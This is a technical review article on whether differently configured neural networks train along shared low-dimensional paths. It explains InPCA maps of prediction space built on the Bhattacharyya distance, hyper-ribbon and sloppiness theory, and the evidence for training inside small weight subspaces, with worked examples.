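Carroll and colleagues compared 24 regression transformers that shared one architecture, so their weights had the same format. Image classifiers often have different architectures. Mao and colleagues trained residual networks, a common design for images, in a small size with 0.3 million weights and a large one with 43.9 million, so one network's weights can't be subtracted from the other's. Their method compares predictions instead, using a distance suited to probabilities, two fixed reference points, and a measure of training progress that doesn't depend on how fast a network trains.

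### A table of probabilities

A classifier assigns a probability p^n(c) to each class c for each image n. If all the networks receive the same N images and choose among the same C classes, each checkpoint can be represented by a table of probabilities with N rows and C columns, whatever its architecture. This table is the checkpoint's point in prediction space. The need for common classes limits the method, because two language models that split text into different tokens do not share a list of classes.

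Mao and colleagues read the whole table as one probability distribution over sequences of labels, y = (y₁, …, y_N). Given the weights, the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the other images, so the probabilities multiply:

P(y) = Π_n p^n(y_n)

Two points serve as landmarks. Ignorance, P₀, assigns probability 1/C to each of the C classes for every image. Truth, P\*, assigns probability 1 to the correct label of every image. Standard random starting weights usually put a network close to ignorance, and training moves it towards truth.

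### Why the choice of distance matters

The distance between two networks u and v is the Bhattacharyya distance per image:

d_B(u, v) = −(1/N) Σ_n log Σ_c √(p_u^n(c) · p_v^n(c))

The inner sum measures overlap, which is 1 when the two networks give identical probabilities for an image and 0 when no class gets positive probability from both. Suppose there is one image and two classes, the first of which is correct. Ignorance is (0.5, 0.5), truth is (1, 0), and a half-trained model predicts (0.9, 0.1). The overlap between ignorance and truth is √0.5 = 0.707, so their distance is 0.347. The distance from ignorance to the model is 0.112, and from the model to truth 0.053.

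The last number is half of the model's loss on this image, which is −log 0.9 = 0.105. The same relation holds for any image under the usual classification loss, because the truth assigns probability only to the correct class. A loss curve therefore shows only each checkpoint's distance to the truth, whereas the method uses the distances between all pairs of checkpoints.

The more familiar Hellinger distance, 2(1 − Π_n Σ_c √(p_u^n(c) · p_v^n(c))), would fail here because it multiplies the overlaps of all the images together. A product of many numbers below 1 is almost zero, so the distance is close to its maximum of 2. The table shows the result when every image has the same probabilities as in the example.

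| Pair | Hellinger, 1 image | Hellinger, 10 images | Hellinger, 100 images | Bhattacharyya, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance and truth | 0.59 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 0.347 |
| Ignorance and model | 0.21 | 1.34 | 2.00 | 0.112 |
| Model and truth | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.99 | 0.053 |

With 100 images, truth, ignorance and the model are almost equally far apart, although the model is much closer to truth than ignorance is. With 50,000 images, nearly every pair of checkpoints would be at distance 2, so a map could not show which ones are more alike. The logarithm in the Bhattacharyya distance turns the product into a sum, and dividing by N makes it an average over images.

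*Visualizing probabilistic models* (Quinn, Clement and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same distance by taking the number of samples to zero. Suppose someone draws N independent samples from each of two models whose overlap is b. More samples make the models easier to tell apart, until every pair looks completely different. The squared Hellinger-type distance per sample is 8(1 − b^N)/N. Since b^N is close to 1 + N·log b when N is small, this tends to −8·log b as N goes to zero, which is 8 times the Bhattacharyya distance. The zero-sample limit is a formal device that physicists also use to study disordered magnets. For very similar distributions, the resulting distance agrees with the Fisher information metric, the standard measure of how easily samples can distinguish two nearby models.

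Because of the logarithm, the distance between two networks is infinite if each is certain of a different class for even one image, however well they agree on the others. Real networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a few confident disagreements can still contribute a lot to the average.

### Progress

Networks train at different speeds, so comparing them at the same step can be misleading. Mao and colleagues give the example of two runs that follow the same path, one twice as fast as the other. Summing the distances between them at each step gives a positive total, even though the paths are identical.

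The clock is based on square roots of probabilities. The probabilities for an image sum to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The shortest curve, or geodesic, between two such points is an arc of a great circle. In the two-class example, the sphere is a circle. If truth is at 0°, ignorance is at 45° and the model is at 18.4°. The model has covered 26.6° of the 45°, so its progress is 0.59.

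With many images, the geodesic from ignorance to truth moves along all the arcs at once, and at position α every image has covered a fraction α of its own arc. A network's progress is the value of α at which the geodesic comes nearest to it:

s = argmin_α (1/N) Σ_n arccos Σ_c √(p^n(c) · p_α^n(c))

Progress is a nonlinear function of the probability of the correct class. At the halfway point of the geodesic, that probability is 0.85 with two classes and 0.66 with ten.

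Progress also differs from accuracy. Mao and colleagues prove that a network which is certain of every answer has progress 1 if its share of errors is below 1 − 1/√C, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, such a network could be wrong on two-thirds of the images and still have progress 1. This happens because the formula averages angles. The images that the network gets right are already at the end of their arcs, and moving the reference point back to suit the others would increase the average angle. In their training runs, progress closely followed training error, so the problem was mostly theoretical there.

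To compare two runs, the researchers compute the progress of every checkpoint, fill in the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints along geodesics, and average the Bhattacharyya distance at equal progress:

d_traj(u, v) = ∫₀¹ d_B(P_u(s), P_v(s)) ds

Two runs that follow the same path at different speeds are at distance zero. The method deliberately discards speed, so researchers have to study it separately. It also works best when progress keeps rising, because the formula needs a single point for each value of progress, s. A network that learned some images and then forgot them would reach the same value twice.

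### InPCA, step by step

Quinn and colleagues introduced intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), which turns these distances into a map. It is related to multidimensional scaling (MDS), a family of methods that place points so that the distances between them match a given list. InPCA starts with a matrix D of the Bhattacharyya distances between all pairs of the m checkpoints and treats these distances as squared lengths. For the 151,407 checkpoints, D has about 23 billion entries.

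The next step is double centring. From each entry of D, the researcher subtracts the average of its row and the average of its column, adds the average of the whole matrix, and multiplies the result by −½:

W = −½ L D L, where L_uv = δ_uv − 1/m

Here δ_uv is 1 when u = v and 0 otherwise. If D held ordinary squared distances, W would hold the dot products of the points' positions, measured from their centre. PCA can be computed from the same matrix, so it gives the same map as MDS on ordinary distances.

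For ignorance, the model and truth, in that order, the centred matrix is

W = [ 0.096  −0.009  −0.087 ; −0.009  −0.002  0.011 ; −0.087  0.011  0.076 ]

Each diagonal entry should be a point's squared distance from the centre, but the model's entry is negative, which is impossible for any arrangement of points on paper. The square roots of the three distances show the same problem. They are 0.589 from ignorance to truth, 0.334 from ignorance to the model and 0.230 from the model to truth. The last two add up to only 0.564, less than the direct distance from ignorance to truth, which breaks the triangle inequality. The angles on the circle add up exactly, but the square root of the Bhattacharyya distance grows faster than the angle, so it is larger for one long arc than for the two shorter arcs combined.

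InPCA keeps this feature of the data. The third step finds the eigenvalues λ_k and eigenvectors U_k of W and sorts them by size, ignoring their signs. In the example they are 0.1749, −0.0046 and 0. The coordinate of checkpoint u on component k is

X_uk = √|λ_k| · U_uk

| Point | First coordinate (positive eigenvalue) | Second coordinate (negative eigenvalue) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | −0.311 | 0.023 |
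| Model | 0.032 | −0.055 |
| Truth | 0.278 | 0.032 |

Squared differences on coordinates with positive eigenvalues add to the distance, and those on coordinates with negative eigenvalues subtract from it. Between ignorance and the model, this gives 0.343² − 0.078² = 0.112, which matches the original distance. Keeping all the coordinates recovers the original distances exactly, a general property of such maps that *Multi-Dimensional Scaling on Groups* (2018) also describes.

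Mao and colleagues call the two kinds of coordinate space-like and time-like, after special relativity, where time contributes to intervals with the opposite sign to space. Distances as drawn on an InPCA plot can therefore differ from the actual distances. Two points that differ by 0.1 on a space-like axis and by 0.1 on a time-like axis look well separated, but the distance between them in those coordinates is zero. On Mao and colleagues' map, truth is drawn more than 4 units from well-trained networks whose actual distance from it is below 0.2.

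Quinn and colleagues illustrate the negative axis with biased coins, which are classifiers with two classes and one input. The first component follows the coin's bias, and the second, which has a negative eigenvalue, follows its variance. An ordinary flat map cannot show the distances between these coins, because a coin that always lands heads is infinitely far from one that always lands tails, yet both are a finite distance from a fair coin.

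### How much of the distances the map keeps

The fourth step is to choose how many components to draw. The measure for this is explained stress:

1 − √( Σ_{k>d} λ_k² / Σ_k λ_k² )

where d is the number of components on the map. Drawing only the first coordinate in the example gives an explained stress of 97.4%.

Explained stress uses the squares of the eigenvalues, whereas explained variance uses the eigenvalues themselves, so the two percentages are not interchangeable. The first three principal components of a long random walk have an explained variance of 82.7% but an explained stress of 91.7%. A random-walk baseline for explained stress therefore has to be calculated as explained stress too.

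The name "explained stress" is also slightly inaccurate, because the quantity measures strain. In the MDS literature, strain is the error in the centred matrix and stress is the error in the distances (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2024, *Neuc-MDS*). Mao and colleagues also use a more direct check, which divides the sum of the absolute errors in all the distances by the sum of the distances and subtracts the result from 1. In the example this gives 97.3%, close to the explained stress, but the two needn't agree.

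Classical MDS drops the negative eigenvalues. In the example, this would leave only the first coordinate and put the model 0.060 from truth instead of 0.053. Deng and colleagues show that, as more positive components are added, the error in the distances may first fall and then rise. The error depends on the sum of the squares of the dropped eigenvalues, the square of their sum, and a third term that is often small. InPCA keeps the largest eigenvalues regardless of sign, which minimises the sum of squares, but the dropped eigenvalues can share a sign, making the square of their sum large. Suppose there is room for one more component and the remaining eigenvalues are 1.0, −0.9 and −0.8. Keeping 1.0 leaves an error of 0.81 + 0.64 + 2.89 = 4.34 from the first two terms, while keeping −0.9 leaves 1.68.

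### Adding a new network

A researcher who trains another network doesn't have to rebuild the map. It is enough to measure the new network's distances to the networks already on it, centre them with the averages of the old matrix, and project the resulting row onto the old eigenvectors:

X_wk = sign(λ_k) · |λ_k|^(−1/2) · Σ_u W_wu U_uk

For a new prediction of (0.6, 0.4), this gives the coordinates (−0.230, −0.018). On the map, its distances to ignorance, the model and truth are 0.0049, 0.0672 and 0.2553, while the actual distances are 0.0051, 0.0674 and 0.2554. The small errors arise because part of the new point lies outside the old map. That part could be much larger for a network that behaved in an entirely new way, as it could for a reference solution projected onto a PCA plot.

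The formula printed in the paper lacks the sign factor. Without it, a copy of a network already on the map would be placed with the opposite sign on every time-like axis. This is harmless if every point on the plot is computed with the same formula, but it matters when old and new points appear together.

The map also depends on which networks were used to build it. Including some checkpoints several times moves the centre and turns the axes, although the distances between the networks stay the same. Mao and colleagues use this effect in a weighted version of InPCA to emphasise chosen networks. They also saved more checkpoints early in training, which could unintentionally give that period more weight, as it could in PCA.

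### Compared with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Ordinary PCA on the probabilities preserves Euclidean distance, under which a change from 0.5 to 0.51 and one from 0.99 to 0.9999 are nearly the same size. Under the Bhattacharyya distance, the second is about 80 times as large, because that change cuts the probability of a mistake by a factor of 100. Ordinary PCA therefore compresses the end of training, where networks differ mainly in how small their probability of a mistake is. When Mao and colleagues ran PCA on the same checkpoints, the first three components explained 91% of the variance, but the runs that appeared close to each other were not the same as in the Bhattacharyya map. For a regression model with Gaussian noise, the two methods agree because the Bhattacharyya distance is proportional to the squared difference between predictions. This made joint PCA a natural choice for Carroll and colleagues'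 transformers.

The symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between probability distributions, can replace the Bhattacharyya distance. *Visualizing probabilistic models in Minkowski space with intensive symmetrized Kullback-Leibler embedding* (Teoh, Quinn and colleagues, 2019) shows that for a large class of models with N parameters, the exact map then needs only N space-like and N time-like coordinates, so a biased coin needs one of each. However, truth is infinitely far from every network that gives any probability to a wrong answer, so this version stretches the last part of training even more.

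t-SNE, like UMAP, keeps near neighbours together at the expense of long distances. That suits a search for clusters better than a study of paths. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, applied several methods to cells from growing brain tissue sampled over 120 days. UMAP and especially t-SNE broke the continuous development into separate clusters, while methods designed for continuous change showed it as a path. Across their four datasets, t-SNE preserved neighbourhoods best, and PCA and MDS preserved the overall layout best. *Stochastic non-metric MDS for noisy high-dimensional data* (2026) reports the same weakness of t-SNE and UMAP on five datasets.

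InPCA has no settings to tune and always gives the same map for the same distances, whereas t-SNE depends on a random seed and on parameters that the user must choose. The methods can also show different features of the same data. Quinn and colleagues applied InPCA, t-SNE and diffusion maps (a method based on random walks between neighbouring points) to the same distances between 50,000 simulated universes. All three recovered the strength of the early universe's density fluctuations first. InPCA's second component followed the expansion rate of the universe, the diffusion map's followed a different parameter, and t-SNE recovered only the fluctuation strength.

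## Do different networks train along the same low-dimensional path?

Mao and colleagues built their InPCA maps to answer this question for image classifiers. They started 3,120 training configurations on CIFAR-10, but numerical errors stopped some of them, leaving 2,296. They used a fully connected network, four convolutional networks (which scan an image with small shared filters) and a vision transformer. They also varied the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), the batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), data augmentation (training on flipped and shifted copies of the images) and the random seed. A smaller experiment on ImageNet covered three architectures in 13 runs. The whole project took about 60,000 GPU hours.

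| Predictions on | Saved models | Dimensions of the prediction space | Stress kept by 3 dimensions | Stress kept by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 151,407 | 450,000 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 151,407 | 90,000 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet training images (a sample of 50,000) | 792 | 49.95 million | 84% | 96% |

On the map, the runs move away from ignorance together and curve towards truth instead of following the geodesic, on which a network would learn every image at the same rate. Mao and colleagues suggest that the paths curve because networks learn easy images first and confusing ones last.

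### What separates one path from another

For the networks that reached zero training error, the researchers measured the distance between every two runs at equal progress and grouped the closest runs into clusters. The clusters mostly matched the architectures. Convolutional networks formed one large cluster, and fully connected networks and vision transformers formed another. Within each cluster, networks at the same progress were about 0.1 apart on average, whereas ignorance and truth are ½·log 10, or about 1.15, apart when there are ten classes.

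The choice of optimiser had the second-largest effect. Among convolutional networks, runs trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, resembled each other more than they resembled runs trained with plain gradient descent. Weight decay and augmentation made little difference on the training images. Learning rate also seemed to matter little, but the test was narrow because the researchers raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. A network trained at ten times the usual rate for its batch size might well behave differently.

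Changing the seed changed the path very little. Throughout training, the median distance between a network and the average of runs that differed only in seed, compared at the same progress, was about 0.05.

Network size mainly affected how fast training progressed along the path. The large residual network had almost 150 times as many weights as the small one and followed a similar path, but it made more progress in the same number of updates. ResNet-50 likewise progressed faster than ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The large CIFAR-10 network also ended with a median test error of 9.6%, against 17.6% for the small one. Mao and colleagues speculate that better training methods could take small networks further along the shared path.

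The paths separate more on test images. The runs still start near ignorance, but they end at distances of up to 0.58 from truth, compared with 0.02 on the training images (leaving out networks with more than 10% training error). Mistakes tend to be shared within an architecture and to differ between architectures. Fully connected networks and vision transformers also split into two branches, depending on whether their training included augmentation. The map is less faithful on the test data, where ten dimensions keep only 56% by the direct check on the distances.

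### How much do the shared endpoints force?

Runs that fit their training set start near ignorance and end near truth, so the endpoints alone may account for part of the low dimension. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose M runs start at one point and end at another, a distance D away. Each run moves steadily along the straight line between the points, with a random detour in directions that no other run uses. The detours are large enough that, at the halfway point, a typical run is D/2 from the line and two runs are 0.71D apart. These runs share only their endpoints and their steady movement between them.

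The shared movement gives the centred matrix an eigenvalue proportional to M·D²/12, because all M runs contribute to it. Each detour belongs to only one run, so on the same scale its eigenvalues are D²/(π²k²) for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., regardless of M. Explained stress uses the squares of the eigenvalues, so the shared one quickly dominates as M grows.

| Runs | Variance explained by one dimension | Stress explained by one dimension |
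|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | about 63% |
| 100 | 33% | 87% |
| 2,296 | 33% | 97% |

The explained stress rises with the number of runs, even though the runs are no more alike. The model uses ordinary distances and evenly spaced checkpoints, and it has nothing like the roughly 1,500 checkpoints on the real map that have 90% error but lie away from ignorance. Its numbers are therefore not a precise baseline for the 76%, but they do show that a high explained stress across thousands of runs is weak evidence of a shared route.

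The distances at equal progress are much better evidence. Suppose that two networks, halfway through training, have each learned half of the images with certainty and give every class equal probability on the rest. If they learned unrelated halves, they differ on half the images, so the distance between them is 0.58, but each is 0.21 from the midpoint of the geodesic. If they learned the same half, the distance between them is 0 and each is still 0.21 from the geodesic. Runs that learn images in independent orders should therefore be closer to the geodesic than to each other. Mao and colleagues found the opposite, as expected if runs share an order of learning. Their runs are close together and all far from the geodesic, so they deviate from it in a similar way that their endpoints don't explain.

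A second result supports the same conclusion. A simpler map used only four points: ignorance, truth, and the average predictions of networks at about 20% and 80% progress. With networks far from the main path left out, it preserved the distances about as well as the first eight dimensions of the full map. Comparing it with a map built from ignorance and truth alone would show how much the bend contributes to this accuracy.

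Other observations are harder to interpret. The map also represents the geodesic well, although no network trained along it, and Mao and colleagues conclude that the low dimension does not come directly from gradient-based training. But if the fit depends mostly on the endpoints, a curve with the same endpoints would fit the map. In an experiment on synthetic data, 200 networks compared at a single early moment did not lie in a few dimensions, but their complete runs did. The simple model behaves the same way, because its detours fill many dimensions at any one moment, while the long shared direction dominates the complete runs.

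The paper has no random baseline with fixed endpoints, although it cites Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on high-dimensional geometry. Such a baseline would be easy to make by shuffling the saved predictions among images of the same class, separately for each run but with the same shuffle at every checkpoint. Every network would keep its loss, accuracy and progress, because truth and ignorance each assign the same probabilities to all images of a class. The shuffle would remove only the agreement between runs about which images are learned first, so the distances between runs should grow. If the explained stress still stayed near 76%, that figure would be little evidence of a shared route.

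### Starting from the wrong answers

Mao and colleagues tested whether the shared starting point matters. They trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then continued training on the correct labels. The second stage therefore began far from ignorance, with networks whose predictions were confident and mostly wrong. They used three sets of random labels and ten weight initialisations.

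The shortest route from such a point to truth stays at least 0.83 from ignorance, but the networks came back to within 0.1 to 0.5 of ignorance. At a progress of about 0.27, usually reached within three epochs, most were less than 0.15 from networks that had started normally. They joined the usual path at different places, so they did not simply forget everything and start again. Three dimensions captured more than 87% of the stress.

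This is good evidence that the path attracts networks that start elsewhere, but it covers only one convolutional architecture and one optimiser. Also, 0.15 is the typical distance between two different configurations. On test images, the restarted networks came close to the usual path in mid-training, then left it and ended with a higher error.

### Hyper-ribbons

Mao and colleagues describe the set of predictions that networks visit during training as a hyper-ribbon. A ribbon is much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick. A hyper-ribbon continues this pattern through many dimensions, each narrower than the last by a roughly constant factor. A path with 50 useful dimensions can therefore look almost three-dimensional.

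The idea comes from models in systems biology that have dozens of unknown rate constants. Many of these constants can change by orders of magnitude without much effect on the fit, and physicists call such models sloppy. One cause is that the model's function is smooth, which limits its flexibility. If the coefficient of x^k in its Taylor series is at most c·2^(−k), the maximum effect of each term on the predictions is about half that of the term before.

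Deep networks don't have this limitation, since they can fit random labels. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, therefore look for the cause in the data and the training procedure. They first note that linear classifiers trained on raw CIFAR-10 pixels, or on fixed features computed from them, follow paths quite similar to those of deep networks. A map built from the linear models alone also represents the deep networks fairly well. The linear models never fit the training data perfectly, so a shared endpoint can't fully explain the similarity.

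Their theory covers linear regression. The model predicts y = w·x, and r is the list of its errors on n training examples. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the errors by a fixed matrix:

r(t+1) = (I − αK)·r(t)

Here α is the learning rate and K holds the dot products between inputs, divided by n. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − αλ at each step. The data therefore decide what the model learns first. The analysis assumes that:

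- the eigenvalues of K fall geometrically, as e^(−(i−1)c), where c measures how sloppy the data are;
- there are fewer examples than weights, and α is below 1/λ₁;
- the true weights and the starting weights are random, with standard deviations σ\* and σ_w.

Random starting weights scatter the runs, and the scatter lasts longest in the directions the model learns slowly. The table gives the total scatter over all steps for α = 0.5, in units of σ_w².

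| Eigenvalue λ | Error left after 10 steps | Scatter over 50 steps | Scatter over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Longer training can raise the dimension of the whole set of runs, because the weakest direction adds almost nothing in a short run but nearly as much as the others in a long one.

All runs share the same targets, so the targets produce the shared part of the path. Their largest eigenvalue, on the same scale and before centring, is at least σ\*² times the sum of the λs. With the three eigenvalues in the table and σ\* ten times σ_w, this lower bound is 110, much larger than the scatter. If σ\* equals σ_w, the eigenvalue can be as low as 1.1, and the scatter matters as much as the shared path. Having σ\* much larger than σ_w is the linear version of starting near ignorance, where small initial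 weights give every run nearly the same predictions.

The 2025 paper maps how many dimensions hold 95% of the variance for different values of c, σ\*/σ_w and the number of steps. When σ\*/σ_w is large, a few dimensions are enough for most settings, and once the ratio reaches about 9, a continuous region of settings needs fewer than three. When the ratio is small and the eigenvalues fall slowly, the runs need many dimensions however long they train. The proven bounds are loose. For 50 examples and c = 0.2, they guarantee only that the eleventh eigenvalue of the target part is at most 6% of the first, and in experiments the decay was typically about twice as fast as the bound.

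Applying this to deep networks takes a further step, because K is fixed in linear regression but the corresponding matrix of a deep network generally changes during training. The theory also uses squared error and ordinary PCA instead of class probabilities and InPCA. The result extends to groups of kernel machines, each with its own fixed matrix, but the guaranteed decay is slower in proportion to the number of machines.

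The two papers also disagree about networks that start far from ignorance. The 2025 paper cites the earlier experiments as showing that these networks' paths are not low-dimensional, but the earlier paper reports the 87% for CIFAR-10 given above, and 85% in ten dimensions for synthetic data with ten different starting regions. It also found a low dimension when the synthetic inputs were not sloppy. The theory allows this if the networks start near ignorance, but the result means that sloppy data are not necessary for low-dimensional paths.

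### Few dimensions do not make the networks the same

Two networks can lie on the same ribbon and still make noticeably different predictions. Mao and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities of 30 networks that differed only in their starting weights. The arithmetic mean had a test error of 25.0% and the harmonic mean 18.9%. The two means would have given the same result if all the networks had predicted the same probabilities.

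Differences inside the networks can be larger still. *The Butterfly Effect* reports that an extremely small change early in training reliably sends otherwise identical runs to different minima, with different weights and internal activations. This sensitivity fades quickly as training proceeds. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) groups trained networks that can be joined in weight space without a rise in loss, and finds that predictions from different groups agree poorly. Both results are compatible with the ribbon, which lies in prediction space. Runs with distant weights can disagree about some images and still have predictions that are close together compared with the distance from ignorance to truth.

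### Other tasks and language models

The group's earlier work, *A picture of the space of typical learnable tasks* (2022), also found low-dimensional structure in prediction space across different tasks. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen ran the closest test for language models in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025). They trained a transformer and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, with six seeds each, on the same texts in the same order. They then compared the log-probabilities the models gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences outside the training data. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between any two models was at least 0.93, even across architectures.

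The predictions of all the models also came closest first to the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. Word frequency, sequence frequency and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variance in the predictions across all 1,418 saved models, which ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. These three measures form a low-dimensional description of the predictions, with axes chosen in advance.

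The objection about shared endpoints applies here too. Any two competent language models will give common words high probabilities and rare ones low probabilities, so a high correlation is partly guaranteed. A correlation of 0.93 also leaves about 14% of the variance unshared. The three-architecture comparison lasted only 4,000 steps, and training on the texts in the same order may have made the runs more alike than usual.

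Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, followed Pythia transformers, a public family with saved checkpoints, for much longer. They estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between models from the log-probability that each checkpoint gave to 10,000 texts. They excluded two of the nine seeds because their loss had spiked. At the end of training, models that differed only in their seed were about 0.1 bits per byte apart. In late training, a model moved only 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte in 1,000 steps, so the seeds had ended at distinguishable points. Models of different sizes were 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte apart, but the larger ones may simply have been further along the same path. Checking this would require comparing models at equal progress.

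Late in training, the path in this space was far from smooth. The squared distance from an earlier checkpoint grew roughly as the elapsed time to the power 0.2, so waiting ten times as long increased it by only about 60%. If the movement is fractional Brownian motion, a type of random motion, this growth rate corresponds to a fractal dimension of about 10. Fractal dimension measures how jagged the path is at small scales, whereas explained stress measures how many directions the large movements need, so a path can have a high fractal dimension even if its large movements need only a few directions.

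## Is the path low-dimensional in the weights as well?

Mao and colleagues found shared paths in the networks' predictions, but the weights can move in a more complicated way. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the function, so a layer with 64 neurons gives the weights 64 directions in which they can move without changing any output.

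Conversely, a low-dimensional path in the weights can produce a high-dimensional path in the outputs. For example, the neuron f(x) = ReLU(x + b) has only one adjustable number, its bias b. As b rises from 1 to 4 in steps of 1, the weights follow a straight line, but the outputs on the probe inputs −1, −2 and −3 go from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). Each step adds a dimension to the output path. With a thousand probe inputs spaced this way and b rising far enough, the path would have a thousand dimensions.

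### Gradients and the steepest directions

The Hessian is a matrix that describes how the loss curves around a checkpoint. It has one row and one column per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight changes. If g is the gradient (the list of slopes along all the weights) and H is the Hessian, a small move δ changes the loss by about

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

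The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. Researchers had already noticed that a classifier's Hessian tends to have about as many large eigenvalues as there are classes, and a great many small ones.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient lies in the span of the top k eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes:

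f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

They trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In all three, the fraction of the gradient in the top ten directions started small and rose close to 1 early in training. After about 100 steps the span of these directions changed little, while the span of the next ten kept changing. When they relabelled the digits as odd or even, the Hessian had two large eigenvalues instead of ten.

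For a wider range of networks, they used a measure that takes less compute, the cosine of the angle between g and Hg. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.99, even with random labels. They estimated that a random vector in the top subspace would score about 0.87. But a gradient along a single flat eigenvector would score 1, so a high score alone doesn't show that the gradient points in steep directions.

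The paper's title depends on a further inference, that a step using only the part of the gradient g in the top subspace should lower the loss nearly as much as a full step. To first order, a step of −ηg lowers the loss by η‖g‖², so this should hold if nearly all of g lies in that subspace. Gur-Ari and colleagues did not test this by training with only that part of the gradient, and warned that dropping the rest at every step might change the course of training.

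### Training inside a chosen subspace

Other researchers restricted training directly. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) describes how to choose d random directions before training and adjust only the position along them:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ holds the starting weights, the d columns of P are the directions, and z holds the d trainable numbers. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives about 90% of normal performance. It was 2,900 for an image network with 62,006 weights.

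Random directions can work because a network has a huge set of solutions. In a room, a random line will hit any plane that it isn't parallel to, but two random lines almost always miss each other. Similarly, in a space of D dimensions, a random flat subspace of dimension d generally meets a flat solution set of dimension s only if d + s is at least D. Intrinsic dimension therefore measures how large the set of solutions is, and we can learn little from it about the path of an ordinary training run. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) reports that the chance of reaching a target loss jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold dimension, which is higher for a stricter target and lower for a better starting point. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) reports that the measured value also depends on the optimiser.

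Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, replaced the random directions with principal components of the training path. They trained a network normally for a while, saved its weights regularly and ran PCA on the saved weights. They then retrained from the same starting weights, adjusting only the position along the top components.

| Network | Data | Dimensions | Test accuracy, all weights | Test accuracy in the subspace |
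|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | CIFAR-10 | 15 | 83.84% | 85.18% |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-100 | 40 | 68.87% | 70.18% |
| DenseNet121 | CIFAR-100 | 40 | 76.76% | 76.34% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 120 | 69.79% | 69.72% |

ResNet8 has 78,330 weights and VGG11 has 28.5 million. With 7,982 random directions, ResNet8 reached only 58.35%.

The explained variance adds little to this evidence. Five components held over 90% of the variance of ResNet8's first 30 epochs, but a random walk of that length would have about 89% in five components. The retraining results are much stronger evidence. VGG11 had 59.90% accuracy after the 100 epochs used to find its subspace, and retraining inside the subspace raised this to 70.18%. Part of the gain probably comes from lowering the learning rate late in the retraining, which ordinary training had not yet done by epoch 100. Li and colleagues also suggest that restricting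 training to the subspace removes noise. This is plausible, because averages of checkpoints lie in or near the subspace, and averaging cancels some of the random movement.

The restriction also limits what a network can memorise. With 90% of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced by random ones, training in 30 dimensions reached 51.0% test accuracy, while ordinary training ended at 24.8%.

However, nobody knows the 40 directions before training. In a faster version of the method, finding them took more than 80% of the total time. Each direction has one number for every weight in the network, so storing the 40 directions for VGG11 takes 1.14 billion numbers.

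### Why training stalls in the steep directions

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran the test that Gur-Ari and colleagues had left open. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 digit images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a small transformer on 1,000 sentences. They used small random batches until the steep part made up more than 95% of the gradient's length (about 90% on the squared measure above). Then they continued training with the full update, with only its steep part, or with only the remainder, recomputing the steep directions at every step.

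The loss stopped falling and rose slowly when the updates kept only their steep part. When they kept only the remainder, it fell as fast as in ordinary training, although this discarded most of every update. The switch to these partial updates came when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so neither network was close to fitting its training data.

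Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that has one steep direction and one shallow one:

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

The gradient is (1000x, y). At the point (0.01, 0.5) it is (10, 0.5), so the x component, along the steep direction, makes up 99.9% of its length. Yet x contributes only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175 at that point, and y contributes the other 0.125.

Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 1000η and y by 1 − η. With η = 0.002, the factor for x is −1, so x alternates between 0.01 and −0.01 while y shrinks by 0.2% per step. The table shows the results after 1,000 steps.

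| Updates used | x | y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| Both parts | 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.052 |
| Steep part only | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| Shallow part only | 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.052 |

To first order, the first step should lower the loss by η‖g‖² = 0.2005, which is more than the whole loss. The curvature term ½ δᵀHδ adds back 0.2000, so the loss falls by only 0.0005, all of it from y.

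In full-batch training at a high learning rate, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η (1,000 in the example) and stays near it, a regime called the edge of stability. The gradient then lies mostly in the steep directions, but Song and colleagues found that training on only the steep part of the gradient fails here too.

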